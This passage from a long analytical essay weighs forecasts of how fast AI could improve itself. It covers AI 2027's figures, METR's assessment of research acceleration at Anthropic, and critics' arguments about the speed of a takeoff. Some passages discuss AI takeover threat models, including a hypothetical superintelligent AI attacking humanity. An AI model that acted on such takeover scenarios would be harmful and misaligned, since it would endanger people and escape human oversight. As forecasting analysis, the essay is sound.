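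The figure of 25 for a superhuman researcher depends on how badly a shortage of chips would hold it back. Researchers who worked 30 times as fast on the same chips would have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of their own work. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers were asked to imagine having a tenth of their computing power, and their median answer was that they would work at 60 percent of their present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent for leading companies, then extrapolated to 22 percent for a thirtieth. They multiplied by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. Finally they cut the total by about half, because identical copies would share the same blind spots:

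30 × 0.22 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5 ≈ 25

A second method started from a survey of five current or former employees of AI companies and gave 24. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, since both methods include the same factor of 2.5, which came from asking eight friends. A third method, which multiplied separate guesses for each benefit, gave 417, but the forecasters set it aside because it felt too high.

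The AI 2027 forecasters added a disclaimer in December 2025 that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. They thought this was unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from.

The model takes March 2027 as given and forecasts only what follows, so none of these figures depends on that date. The date comes from a companion paper, *Timelines Forecast*, published by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo runs. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later because they thought there was a good chance of a long delay. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

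### How the dates have fared

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its own scenario's forecasts for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each forecast a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as expected. Overall, the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace.

Progress on individual measures varied widely around the average. AI 2027 forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly ahead of the forecast of $18 billion. The speed-up that AI gave to research was far behind, with a grade of 17 percent. One of the authors explained in a discussion on Second Thoughts that this grade came mostly from a change of mind about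 how much AI had been helping at the start.

At 65 percent of the expected pace, everything takes about one and a half times as long. An event the scenario dated to January 2027, 21 months after publication, moves to December 2027, and one dated to December 2027 moves to May 2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

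This calculation also makes the takeoff 50% longer, although no takeoff occurred in 2025. At the time, Kokotajlo still estimated that the takeoff would last about one year, and Lifland estimated about two.

AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous models had. By April 2026, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

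In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reassessed the scenario and estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo's own estimate was about 75 percent. At that pace the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, while at 60 percent it would arrive in early 2028. The project also forecast the date in three other ways, by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programming, the length of task it can complete, and the leading company's revenue.

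Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 times their unaided speed. He expected the gain to double every five months, and thought the automated coder would make programming about 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The starting speed-up is not well known, however. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked its staff how much faster AI made them, and their average answer was 4 times. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study of programmers. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 makes Kokotajlo's date a year later.

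All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs to all three and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards what they already believed.

### Driverless cars, and errors in the other direction

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, objects that promises about AI have often come true late or not at all. Driverless cars are one of his examples. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

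Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in 2020. By early 2026 it provided more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and Baidu ran similar services in several Chinese cities. Driverless cars are therefore no longer an example of a technology that does not work. Brin's forecast was about three years early for people in part of Arizona and at least nine years early for most of the world, where nobody can yet hail a driverless taxi.

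Self-driving cars are an imperfect precedent for automated research. A self-driving car must handle rare events from its first day because a mistake can kill somebody, while a researcher can discard a program that fails. Waymo also needs vehicles, depots and permission in each new city, but a company can run a new AI programmer on chips it already owns.

Marcus's example is more relevant to the last few percent of the work. Prototype cars could handle most driving many years before anyone could safely remove the driver. An automated coder likewise has to do every kind of programming task, so a few hard ones could delay it for years. There could be a similar delay between the automated coder and the automated researcher, which would make the takeoff slower as well as later.

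Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, asked how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts in the field gave it 8.6 percent on average, and people with outstanding records on other questions gave it 2.3 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The institute has since warned that its median expert still seems to substantially underestimate progress on such tests.

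Some people who follow AI for a living have made the same mistake more recently. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a mid-January forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete was clearly too cautious by early March. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a similar error. Its writer had expected that, when software tasks were easy and inexpensive to check, AI could complete ones about four times as long as those it could complete in METR's tests, but the ratio seemed to be about twenty.

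Forecasts in a single survey can be both too high and too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed forecasts for that year. On average, the forecasters expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by December, and the actual score was 81. But they underestimated the leading companies' revenues by a factor of about two.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, graded all 69 of the forecasts it made between 2018 and 2025, most of them for the following twelve months. It counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, and some of the misses came true after the deadline. The hit rate of 48 percent is close to the 45 percent that Albright's judges gave Kahn and Wiener, who were forecasting more than thirty years ahead.

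### When improvement feeds on itself

How long a takeoff would last depends mostly on whether research gets harder more quickly than AI gets better at it.

Each improvement in AI makes research faster, but the next improvement is usually harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating only if the faster research more than makes up for the added difficulty. Economists and forecasters often express this condition with a number, *r*. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's version, the speed of research doubles *r* times each time the total research effort so far doubles.

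Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips, and the first doubling of total effort takes 12 months. Each doubling requires twice as much work as the one before, but the AI now works 2ʳ times as fast. The following doublings take roughly:

| *r* | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
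| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |

If *r* stays at 2, any number of doublings fits into two years, until the research reaches some physical limit. If *r* is 0.5, AI still does all the work, but progress slows down. So *r* = 1 is a threshold, much as *k* = 1 was in the Chicago reactor. Physicists could measure *k* while it was still below 1, but nobody can yet measure *r* directly, because people still do much of the work in AI research.

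Kokotajlo and Lifland assume values of *r* well above 1. They assume that an AI as good as a median researcher requires about 10 years of research effort, and that a superhuman researcher requires 5 more. If those 5 years of effort make research 5 times as fast, *r* is about 4. If the second step takes 10 years of effort instead, *r* is about 2.3.

AI 2027's later milestones imply lower values of *r*. Between the superhuman and the superintelligent researcher, total effort rises from 15 years to 34 and the speed-up from 25 to 250, so *r* is about 2.8. In the last step, effort rises from 34 years to 129 and the speed-up from 250 to 2,000, so *r* is about 1.6. The median case therefore includes diminishing returns, but *r* never falls below 1 before superintelligence. If it did, the takeoff would slow down partway, perhaps with AI already better than any human researcher. The assumption that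 *r* stays above 1 is probably the most important one, and it rests on small surveys and judgement.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

From August to October 2026, four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, trying to find out how much AI was already speeding up the company's research. They saw internal data and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

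Anthropic appeared to be improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index combining many test scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

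METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply started adding computing power faster. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but called this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff mostly used AI as an assistant, and people still directed the research.

These estimates are uncertain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR pointed out that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4.

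Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that people needed far more and better evidence.

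Anthropic's estimates had been rising for some weeks. The company found no sustained doubling of its pace in the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The blogger TheZvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the same document put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. The document for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7, and METR reached 1.9 by adding newer models that Anthropic had not released. These estimates use much of the same data, so they are not three independent confirmations.

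Anthropic's other figures look more dramatic but are weaker evidence about speed. Its R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a task that Claude leads may never have been a bottleneck. In informal polls in October, staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

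If METR is right, AI is contributing more to research than AI 2027 expected at this point. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. At the start of the year, they had graded the scenario as far too optimistic on roughly the same measure.

A faster pace does not show that *r* is above 1. AI could double the speed of research once, which would make progress faster without making it keep accelerating. Anthropic was also still adding computing power, even if not at an increasing rate, while the takeoff model holds the supply fixed. A test of whether *r* is above 1 would have to check that progress kept accelerating without more chips or people, and a company with competitors is unlikely to run one. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next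 twelve months, but it had changed its mind several times during the investigation and was not confident about this.

### Messier work at OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks forecasters have relied too much on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses figures from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI to argue that real work is messier than the tests, and that AI can complete much shorter pieces of it. He found that the length of real task AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. He thinks the gap is widening every month.

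Redwood Research also found that the tasks AI could handle were shorter in companies' everyday work than in METR's tests, but it put the difference at a factor of 2 or 3 and did not think the gap was growing quickly. Naam's evidence that the gap is widening covers only a few months at one company, so it is easy to overstate.

Naam and METR may both be right. METR studied Anthropic, while Naam had little data from Anthropic because the company has not published the kind of detail that OpenAI has. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, while Naam measured work whose goals and results are often unclear.

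Messy work matters a good deal to the takeoff model because a superhuman coder becomes a superhuman researcher largely by getting better at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Companies have more trouble training AI to do this because nobody can check the answers quickly. There is some early contrary evidence. Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research judgement, but those results also came from tasks with answers that people could verify.

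### Late, but possibly still fast

If a company built a superhuman coder in 2031 and a superintelligence in 2032, AI 2027 would have been four years too early but still right about how quickly superintelligence would follow the coder.

The two forecasts are not completely independent, though, so the reason for a delay matters. If the coder is late because companies cannot get enough electricity for their data centres, we learn little about *r*. If it is late because AI helps researchers less than expected, that is also evidence for a slower takeoff. The forecasters' December 2025 revision was partly of the second kind. They moved their date for full coding automation back by several years, in large part because they expected less help from AI before that point. METR's findings now suggest that they may have been right the first time.

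They have also revised their views on speed for reasons unrelated to dates. The August version of the model accounts for the time a company usually has to spend training a new AI before it can benefit from a better method, however clever its researchers are. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead went further and allowed a 25 percent chance that unknown delays would prevent any takeoff shorter than six months. He also thought takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely, because AI would help to design and make chips, an effect the model leaves out.

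The METR report changed the dates again. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish author, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November 2026 all the update's authors expected one in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed the work. Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

Not everyone who worries about the same dangers accepts this timeline. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half and thought some people were overreacting. He also pointed out that when growth is exponential, a small change in the acceleration can move a date a long way. For example, one new report led Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, to move his forecast by more than a year.

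Nobody had built a superhuman coder by November 2026, so the one year that Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for takeoff had not begun. The first step, from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, will be the easiest to check. They expect it to take about four months and give a 90 percent chance that it will take less than a year. If a company still needs people to choose its experiments two years after it gets the coder, that will be strong evidence against their estimate of speed, whenever the coder arrives.

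## Does a wrong "never" make a fast takeover more likely?

Kokotajlo and Lifland defend their one-year takeoff with estimates of how much AI will speed up research. Other people defend a fast takeoff with precedents. They argue that Newcomb wrongly said nobody could fly and Rutherford wrongly said nobody could release atomic energy, so the experts who dismiss a sudden AI takeover today could be wrong too. This argument uses mistakes about whether something could happen to support a conclusion about how fast something will happen.

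### When "never" drops out

In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance that nobody ever builds an AI that could do all AI research without human help, a 50 percent chance that somebody builds one and the effects are slow, and a 10 percent chance that somebody builds one and the effects are fast. Then a company builds one.

| | Never | Slow | Fast | Odds of fast to slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
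| At the start | 40% | 50% | 10% | 1 to 5 |
| A company builds it | 0% | 83.3% | 16.7% | 1 to 5 |
| Evidence twice as likely if fast | 0% | 71.4% | 28.6% | 2 to 5 |

"Fast" rises to 16.7 percent because 10 is a sixth of the 60 points that remain. "Slow" rises by the same proportion, so the odds between them stay at 1 to 5. Those odds change only according to this rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if fast / chance of the evidence if slow)

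The company builds the machine in both remaining cases, so its success doesn't change the odds. Suppose the company then finds that each improvement takes less time than the last on the same chips. If this finding is twice as likely when the effects will be fast, the odds of "fast" double and its probability rises to 28.6 percent.

Stories about Newcomb and Rutherford are weaker evidence than a working machine. After hearing them, she might cut "never" from 40 percent to 25 percent, which would raise "fast" only from 10 percent to 12.5 percent.

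Someone who had been almost certain of "never" would have to change their mind much more. If they had started with 94 percent for "never", 5 for "slow" and 1 for "fast", the working machine would raise their probability of "fast" from 1 percent to 16.7 as well. That is a good reason to start taking precautions, but they have no new reason to favor "fast" over "slow". AI Impacts' count of sudden jumps in performance could help somebody choose the starting odds, though it didn't measure takeoffs.

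### When a failed "never" does affect the odds

The example assumes that a mistake about possibility tells us nothing about speed. That assumption fails in three situations:

- **The objection to speed is itself an impossibility claim.** "No project could ever do this in a week" is a "never" with a duration attached. Its author may have ruled out one method and forgotten the others, as Newcomb did.
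- **The objection rests on the authority of people who were wrong before.** If someone expects slow effects only because a professor does, and the professor also said the machine was impossible, they should trust the professor less about speed.
- **Both mistakes have the same cause.** A sceptic might believe that people will always have to supply the important ideas. The sceptic would then expect AI never to do research alone, and would also expect it to improve only as fast as people think. If an AI starts supplying the ideas, both expectations lose their support.

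Someone who stops trusting an expert should return to the odds they would have given without that expert. Suppose they would have put the odds of fast to slow at 1 to 2, but moved to 1 to 5 on the professor's word. If they now ignore the professor, they go back to 1 to 2, or about 33 percent for "fast" once "never" is ruled out. They should not start believing the opposite of whatever the professor says. Newcomb was wrong about flying machines, but his doubts about them as cheap passenger transport remained correct for decades.

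Few critics of a fast takeover make only one kind of objection, so it helps to sort their arguments one at a time.

### A turning point, as in a film

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it is silly to dismiss takeover scenarios as science fiction, because self-driving cars and talking computers were science fiction a generation ago. In Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, he objects to the sudden turning point in these scenarios. In the film *The Imitation Game*, Alan Turing has an idea in a bar, races back to his machine and breaks the German codes in under three minutes. In reality, thousands of people worked on the codes, and Turing and his colleagues spent months refining their methods. Lee thinks the moment when an AI reaches human level and takes off is similarly unrealistic.

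Lee also draws evidence from Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3.1 models, in which he counted more than 30 places where the company had used earlier models to filter or produce training data. AI was already helping to build AI, but the number of people credited had grown from about 170 for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1. Lee expected AI to write 80, 90 or 95 percent of the code for new models within a few years, without any clear moment when it took over.

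No failed denial of flight or nuclear energy counts against this argument, since Lee denies only the sudden change. He goes wrong, I think, on a narrower point, when he says that handing AI the rest of the work need not bring a sudden gain because AI will already be doing most of it. One of his readers answered that self-improvement becomes the main force only after AI has removed the last few human bottlenecks. If the AI's part takes almost no time,

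speed-up = 1 / share of the work that people still do

At 80 percent automation, the work goes 5 times as fast, at 95 percent 20 times, and at 99 percent 100 times. The last few percent therefore bring the largest gains, at least until the team has to wait for experiments to run.

Those last few percent may take many years, however, as they did for self-driving cars. Another reader called the belief that the remaining problems will vanish at some critical threshold "a form of magical thinking". The Chicago reactor did have such a threshold, but that doesn't show that AI research has one.

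Lee also doubts that one AI would dominate the others. A person who would lose to the best chess software has a much fairer fight with chess software of their own. He expects companies to sell many copies of each model because the world has more computing power than one copy can use. This is plausible for ordinary products, but a company could keep its best model to itself for a few months and use the copies for its own research, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

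### "Simply absurd"

James Fodor thinks that superhuman AI is quite likely, even if it takes a century, so past cases where people wrongly said "never" do not contradict him either. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, he argues that Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff is circular. Bostrom suggests, for example, that the gap between a dull person and Einstein may be tiny on the full scale of possible intelligence, so an AI could cross it quickly. Fodor answers that we cannot infer how long the crossing takes from how short the distance is. A reader replied that distance and time should at least be correlated. That seems right, but a correlation is far from enough to show that a takeoff would take only days.

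Fodor's own arguments are mostly about time. Developers would have to make many specialised parts of an AI work together, which takes trial and error. Some calculations cannot be split among many processors, so adding hardware would not speed them up much. An AI that wanted to dominate the world would also need factories, energy supplies, permits and lawyers.

In places, though, Fodor turns these difficulties into a "never". He calls progress from below human level to far above it in days or hours "simply absurd", and says that nothing like it has ever happened. In 1938, there had also never been an explosive thousands of times as powerful as TNT. Past denials that proved wrong are a reason to give less weight to the lack of precedent than to his points about factories and permits. Another reader advised Fodor to drop the word "absurd", partly because it makes a writer look unable to think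 about small probabilities.

Comments under the essay also show how hard it is to rule out every method. One reader supposed that self-copying machines could extract uranium from the sea and build a million nuclear missiles in about two hours. Another calculated that they would need more water than the Mediterranean holds, though the second reader's own figures give about half that amount. The first reader conceded the point and proposed a different weapon. The calculation ruled out only one plan, whereas Fodor's point about factories applies to any plan that needs a lot of equipment.

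### Cargo and calendar time

Kevin Kelly ends *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, with a story from Micronesia. During the Second World War, aircraft dropped food and goods on remote islands and then stopped coming. Religious cults formed to pray for more, and Kelly writes that many people were still waiting fifty years later. He suggests that belief in superhuman AI could become another cargo cult, with followers waiting for it decade after decade.

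The comparison is about whether the cargo will come and how long people have waited, so it has no bearing on how quickly things would change if it came.

Several of Kelly's other arguments are close to impossibility claims. He thinks "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. For example, a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He predicts that no single AI will do everything better than people, just as no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He also asks why human intelligence could not already be at the maximum. The history of failed denials is a fair reason to be wary of these arguments. Kelly himself says he could be wrong and puts the probability of some sort of AI singularity at "greater than zero".

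His argument against "thinkism" is different because it would still stand if somebody built a superhuman AI tomorrow. Thinkism is his name for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. Like Fodor, he answers that experiments take time, and he adds that simulations run faster than reality only by leaving something out.

The argument is strongest for biology and physics. Kelly also applies it to designing better minds, but it is weaker there because many of the experiments consist of running software.

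Kelly also objected, in 2017, that he could find no evidence of AI doubling in power at regular intervals. The inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that exponentially more effort was adding capability only one level at a time. Researchers have since found that the length of software tasks AI can complete does grow roughly exponentially. Kurzweil's remark still matters, because such a rise in the effort required would lower *r*, the number that determines whether a takeoff keeps accelerating.

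### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow change. Their 2025 essay compares AI with electricity and other technologies that were slow to transform the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

They do not expect AI research to stall. In a later guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, they write that effects will be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because companies first have to turn a model into a product, users then have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change. They note that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users tried one on any given day. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century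 technology, although its drawbacks are obvious. An AI does not remove such obstacles by redesigning itself to be smarter.

This is an argument about transition speed. Newcomb's mistake does not weaken it, and the slow spread of passenger flight supports it.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying software to detect sepsis, when the boldest users will set the pace. As evidence that doctors did not wait for their hospitals, it cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only about 12 percent of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up one percentage point in a year. The two surveys probably counted different things, and neither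 gives the hours of use, a figure Narayanan and Kapoor consider essential.

The figures for doctors matter less than they seem to, because the AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model on the day it is ready. If AI can learn most of what it needs inside the company, hospitals could take thirty years to adopt it without slowing the takeoff. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* treats this as a central issue, asking whether developers can build AGI in an ivory tower. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed suggests that AI companies adopt their own tools quickly, but it does not show that they can do without the outside world.

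Narayanan and Kapoor doubt there will be a single discontinuous moment when AI begins to improve itself. The AI Futures Project agrees and says its model has very steep curves but no discontinuities. Outsiders often mistake this point of agreement for the main dispute between the two sides.

### The "never" inside the slow forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor make one impossibility claim, that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. As a test, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how accurate such forecasts can be, and that the best human forecasters are already close to that limit.

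The AI Futures Project accepts that intelligence has limits but sees no reason to put them at the human level. Similarly, the fastest human runner reaches 25 miles an hour, which is far below the physical limit, the speed of light. The project also cites a half-serious 2017 paper that applies the usual objections to superintelligence to size instead, and so "proves" that no machine can be larger than a person. Some sizes are hard to compare, such as those of a long thin snake and a person, but a jumbo jet is plainly bigger than a person.

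Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this misses their point, because they count tools, training and AI itself as part of human ability. They also think forecasting differs from chess, where a lot of calculation gives a machine a decisive advantage.

By the rule in the example, if they turn out to be wrong about superintelligence, that need not change anyone's view of speed. They could be wrong about elections and still be right about hospitals. But they also say that their view and that of *AI 2027* are each coherent wholes, and that if they are wrong, they will more likely be wrong "wholesale" than slightly. In a footnote, they add that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. By their own account, then, a mistake about superintelligence and a mistake about speed would probably have a common cause. A failed "never" from them would therefore be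 better evidence for speed than Newcomb's or Rutherford's.

### A late technology can spread quickly

People who cite AI's missed deadlines can make the same mistake in reverse. In the invented example, suppose half the "slow" cases and half the "fast" ones would have happened by now, but none has. "Slow" falls from 50 points to 25 and "fast" from 10 to 5. After rescaling, "never" rises to 57 percent and "fast" falls to 7 percent, but the odds of "fast" to "slow" are still 1 to 5.

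A delay can even make the eventual change faster, because complementary technologies keep improving in the meantime. Cameras and internet connections, for example, improved before Zoom's sudden growth in 2020.

Bostrom makes a similar argument about AI, which Fodor summarises and disputes. If programmers lack one key insight for years while computers get cheaper, they will have a large stock of unused computing power when they find it. Bostrom calls this a hardware overhang. If the price of computing halves every two years and the insight comes ten years late, the same budget will run 32 times as many copies of the program. There could also be a content overhang, in which a new AI quickly learns from the mass of text people have already written.

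Fodor thinks this is implausible because researchers would already be testing their best designs on the largest machines they could afford. He also says the relevant time is how long it takes to design the next version, not how long an existing version needs to read a library. One of Fodor's readers quotes Paul Christiano as saying that the first form of a key insight usually either appears long before anyone needs it or is weak and improves gradually. Christiano thinks nuclear weapons are probably the best exception to the rule that worse versions come first.

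Szilard's experience fits Bostrom's idea rather well. Szilard went almost five years without a suitable element, then detected the neutrons within about two months of hearing about fission. The 2012 image-recognition contest is a weaker example. Graphics cards and photographs were already available for neural networks to use, but the jump in accuracy was modest.

So the size of an overhang depends on what caused the delay. The complements may all be ready if people were waiting for an idea, but there is no spare hardware if they were waiting for hardware. AI companies now compete for chips, so Fodor's objection to a hardware overhang looks strong. But the chips a company needs to train a model can afterwards run many copies of it. A long pause in training would probably create a larger overhang if chip production continued.

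### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, readily admit that they cannot date the arrival of dangerous AI. Their *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* separates easy predictions from hard ones. Szilard could warn the American government in 1939 that nuclear weapons were possible, but he could not have said that the first one would be ready in six years. They think smarter-than-human AI is a similar case, and that not knowing when it will come is different from knowing that it is far away.

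Yudkowsky and Soares point to the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users in 2021 expected the first truly general AI in 2049. The estimate moved to 2037 a year later and to 2033 the year after that. These changes show that forecasters soon came to think their earlier estimates were too late, but they aren't evidence about how long a takeoff would last. Yudkowsky and Soares are also careless with one precedent. They say Wilbur Wright predicted that flight would take a thousand years, but his own 1908 speech gives the figure as fifty.

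Whether speed is an easy or a hard call depends on how well people understand the process. Once physicists knew how many neutrons a fission releases and how fast those neutrons travel, they could predict that a bomb would explode in about a millionth of a second. They could not have predicted nearly as well how long the factories would take to build. For an AI takeoff, the equivalent of the neutron data would be a measurement of *r*, which nobody has made. Speed is therefore a hard call for now, even for someone who is certain that superhuman AI will arrive.

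Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people have to act while they are still uncertain, a conclusion that does not require a fast takeoff. They also say there is a strong chance that nobody will know the date until it is too late for governments to respond. This second claim depends on speed or secrecy, and Szilard's example establishes neither.

### "Not by 2043"

Readers can easily mistake a very low probability by a given date for a "never". In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance at 0.4 percent. They also say that AGI is possible, likely, and a potential threat to humanity's existence, and that the chances are much higher after 2043. Sanders was working at OpenAI when he wrote this.

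They set a demanding standard. By 2043, AI would have to do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour, with robots for the physical part. They multiply ten probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for such an AI | 60% |
| AI that learns faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
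| Enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| No delay from regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No delay from war | 70% |
| No delay from pandemics | 90% |
| No delay from a severe depression | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost certain to give a low result, but reply that their steps are general enough to cover any design. That is the right answer to Gwern's complaint about critics who rule out only one method.

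They will have been right if such an AI arrives in 2050, but will have made a timing error if it arrives in 2040. Several of their steps concern how fast people can build chip factories, power stations and robots. If they are wrong because they greatly underestimated that speed, the error will also be evidence for a faster transition.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4 percent estimate is of little use for judging the chance of a sudden takeover. They distinguish scenarios in which many AIs gradually take over ordinary work from those in which one superintelligent AI destroys humanity in a single attack. Cost would hardly matter to an attack that only has to happen once, and the AI would not need to replace workers throughout the economy. Their first two steps, which cover only the software, multiply to 24 percent. That is not the probability of an attack either, because an AI can learn quickly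 without being superintelligent or hostile. But the gap between the two figures shows how much the requirements about cost and scale lower the estimate.

### Choosing a history

Each side can cite history that supports its view. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but expect slower growth, and strong skeptics think such forecasts are not worth making. The paper traces the dispute to three questions: whether intelligence without biology is possible, how far back and ahead a forecaster should look, and whether progress will accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate.

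Transformationalists tend to choose very long histories of acceleration. In the early twentieth century the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling, extended the pattern to human thought, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Kurzweil starts his curve at the Big Bang. He accepts that progress in each technology eventually levels off, but believes another technology always follows and improves faster.

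Theodore Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks the whole curve will level off too. Growth towards a ceiling follows an S-curve, which is hard to tell from exponential growth in its early years. If something starts at 1 percent of its ceiling, three doublings take an exponential curve to 8 percent, while the S-curve reaches about 7.5. After six doublings the figures are 64 and 39. Even if growth is certain to follow an S-curve, its ceiling could be far above human ability. Modis himself put the ceiling for internet use too low, at around 72 percent, when use in the United States has passed 90.

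Sceptics usually argue from recent economic history. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study which found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so a field has to double its effort that often to maintain its pace. This is a real reason to expect slower progress. But people supplied that effort, and increasing it by about 5.5 percent a year was enough to maintain the pace. The dispute about takeoff is over what happens if AI can increase research effort much faster.

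Fisher and Severini conclude that such disagreements are largely philosophical and may never have full answers. Their argument is persuasive about the Big Bang, but less so about the questions that matter most for speed. Researchers can check whether AI is making research faster, as METR has begun to do, and Modis's ceiling for internet use was specific enough to be proved wrong.

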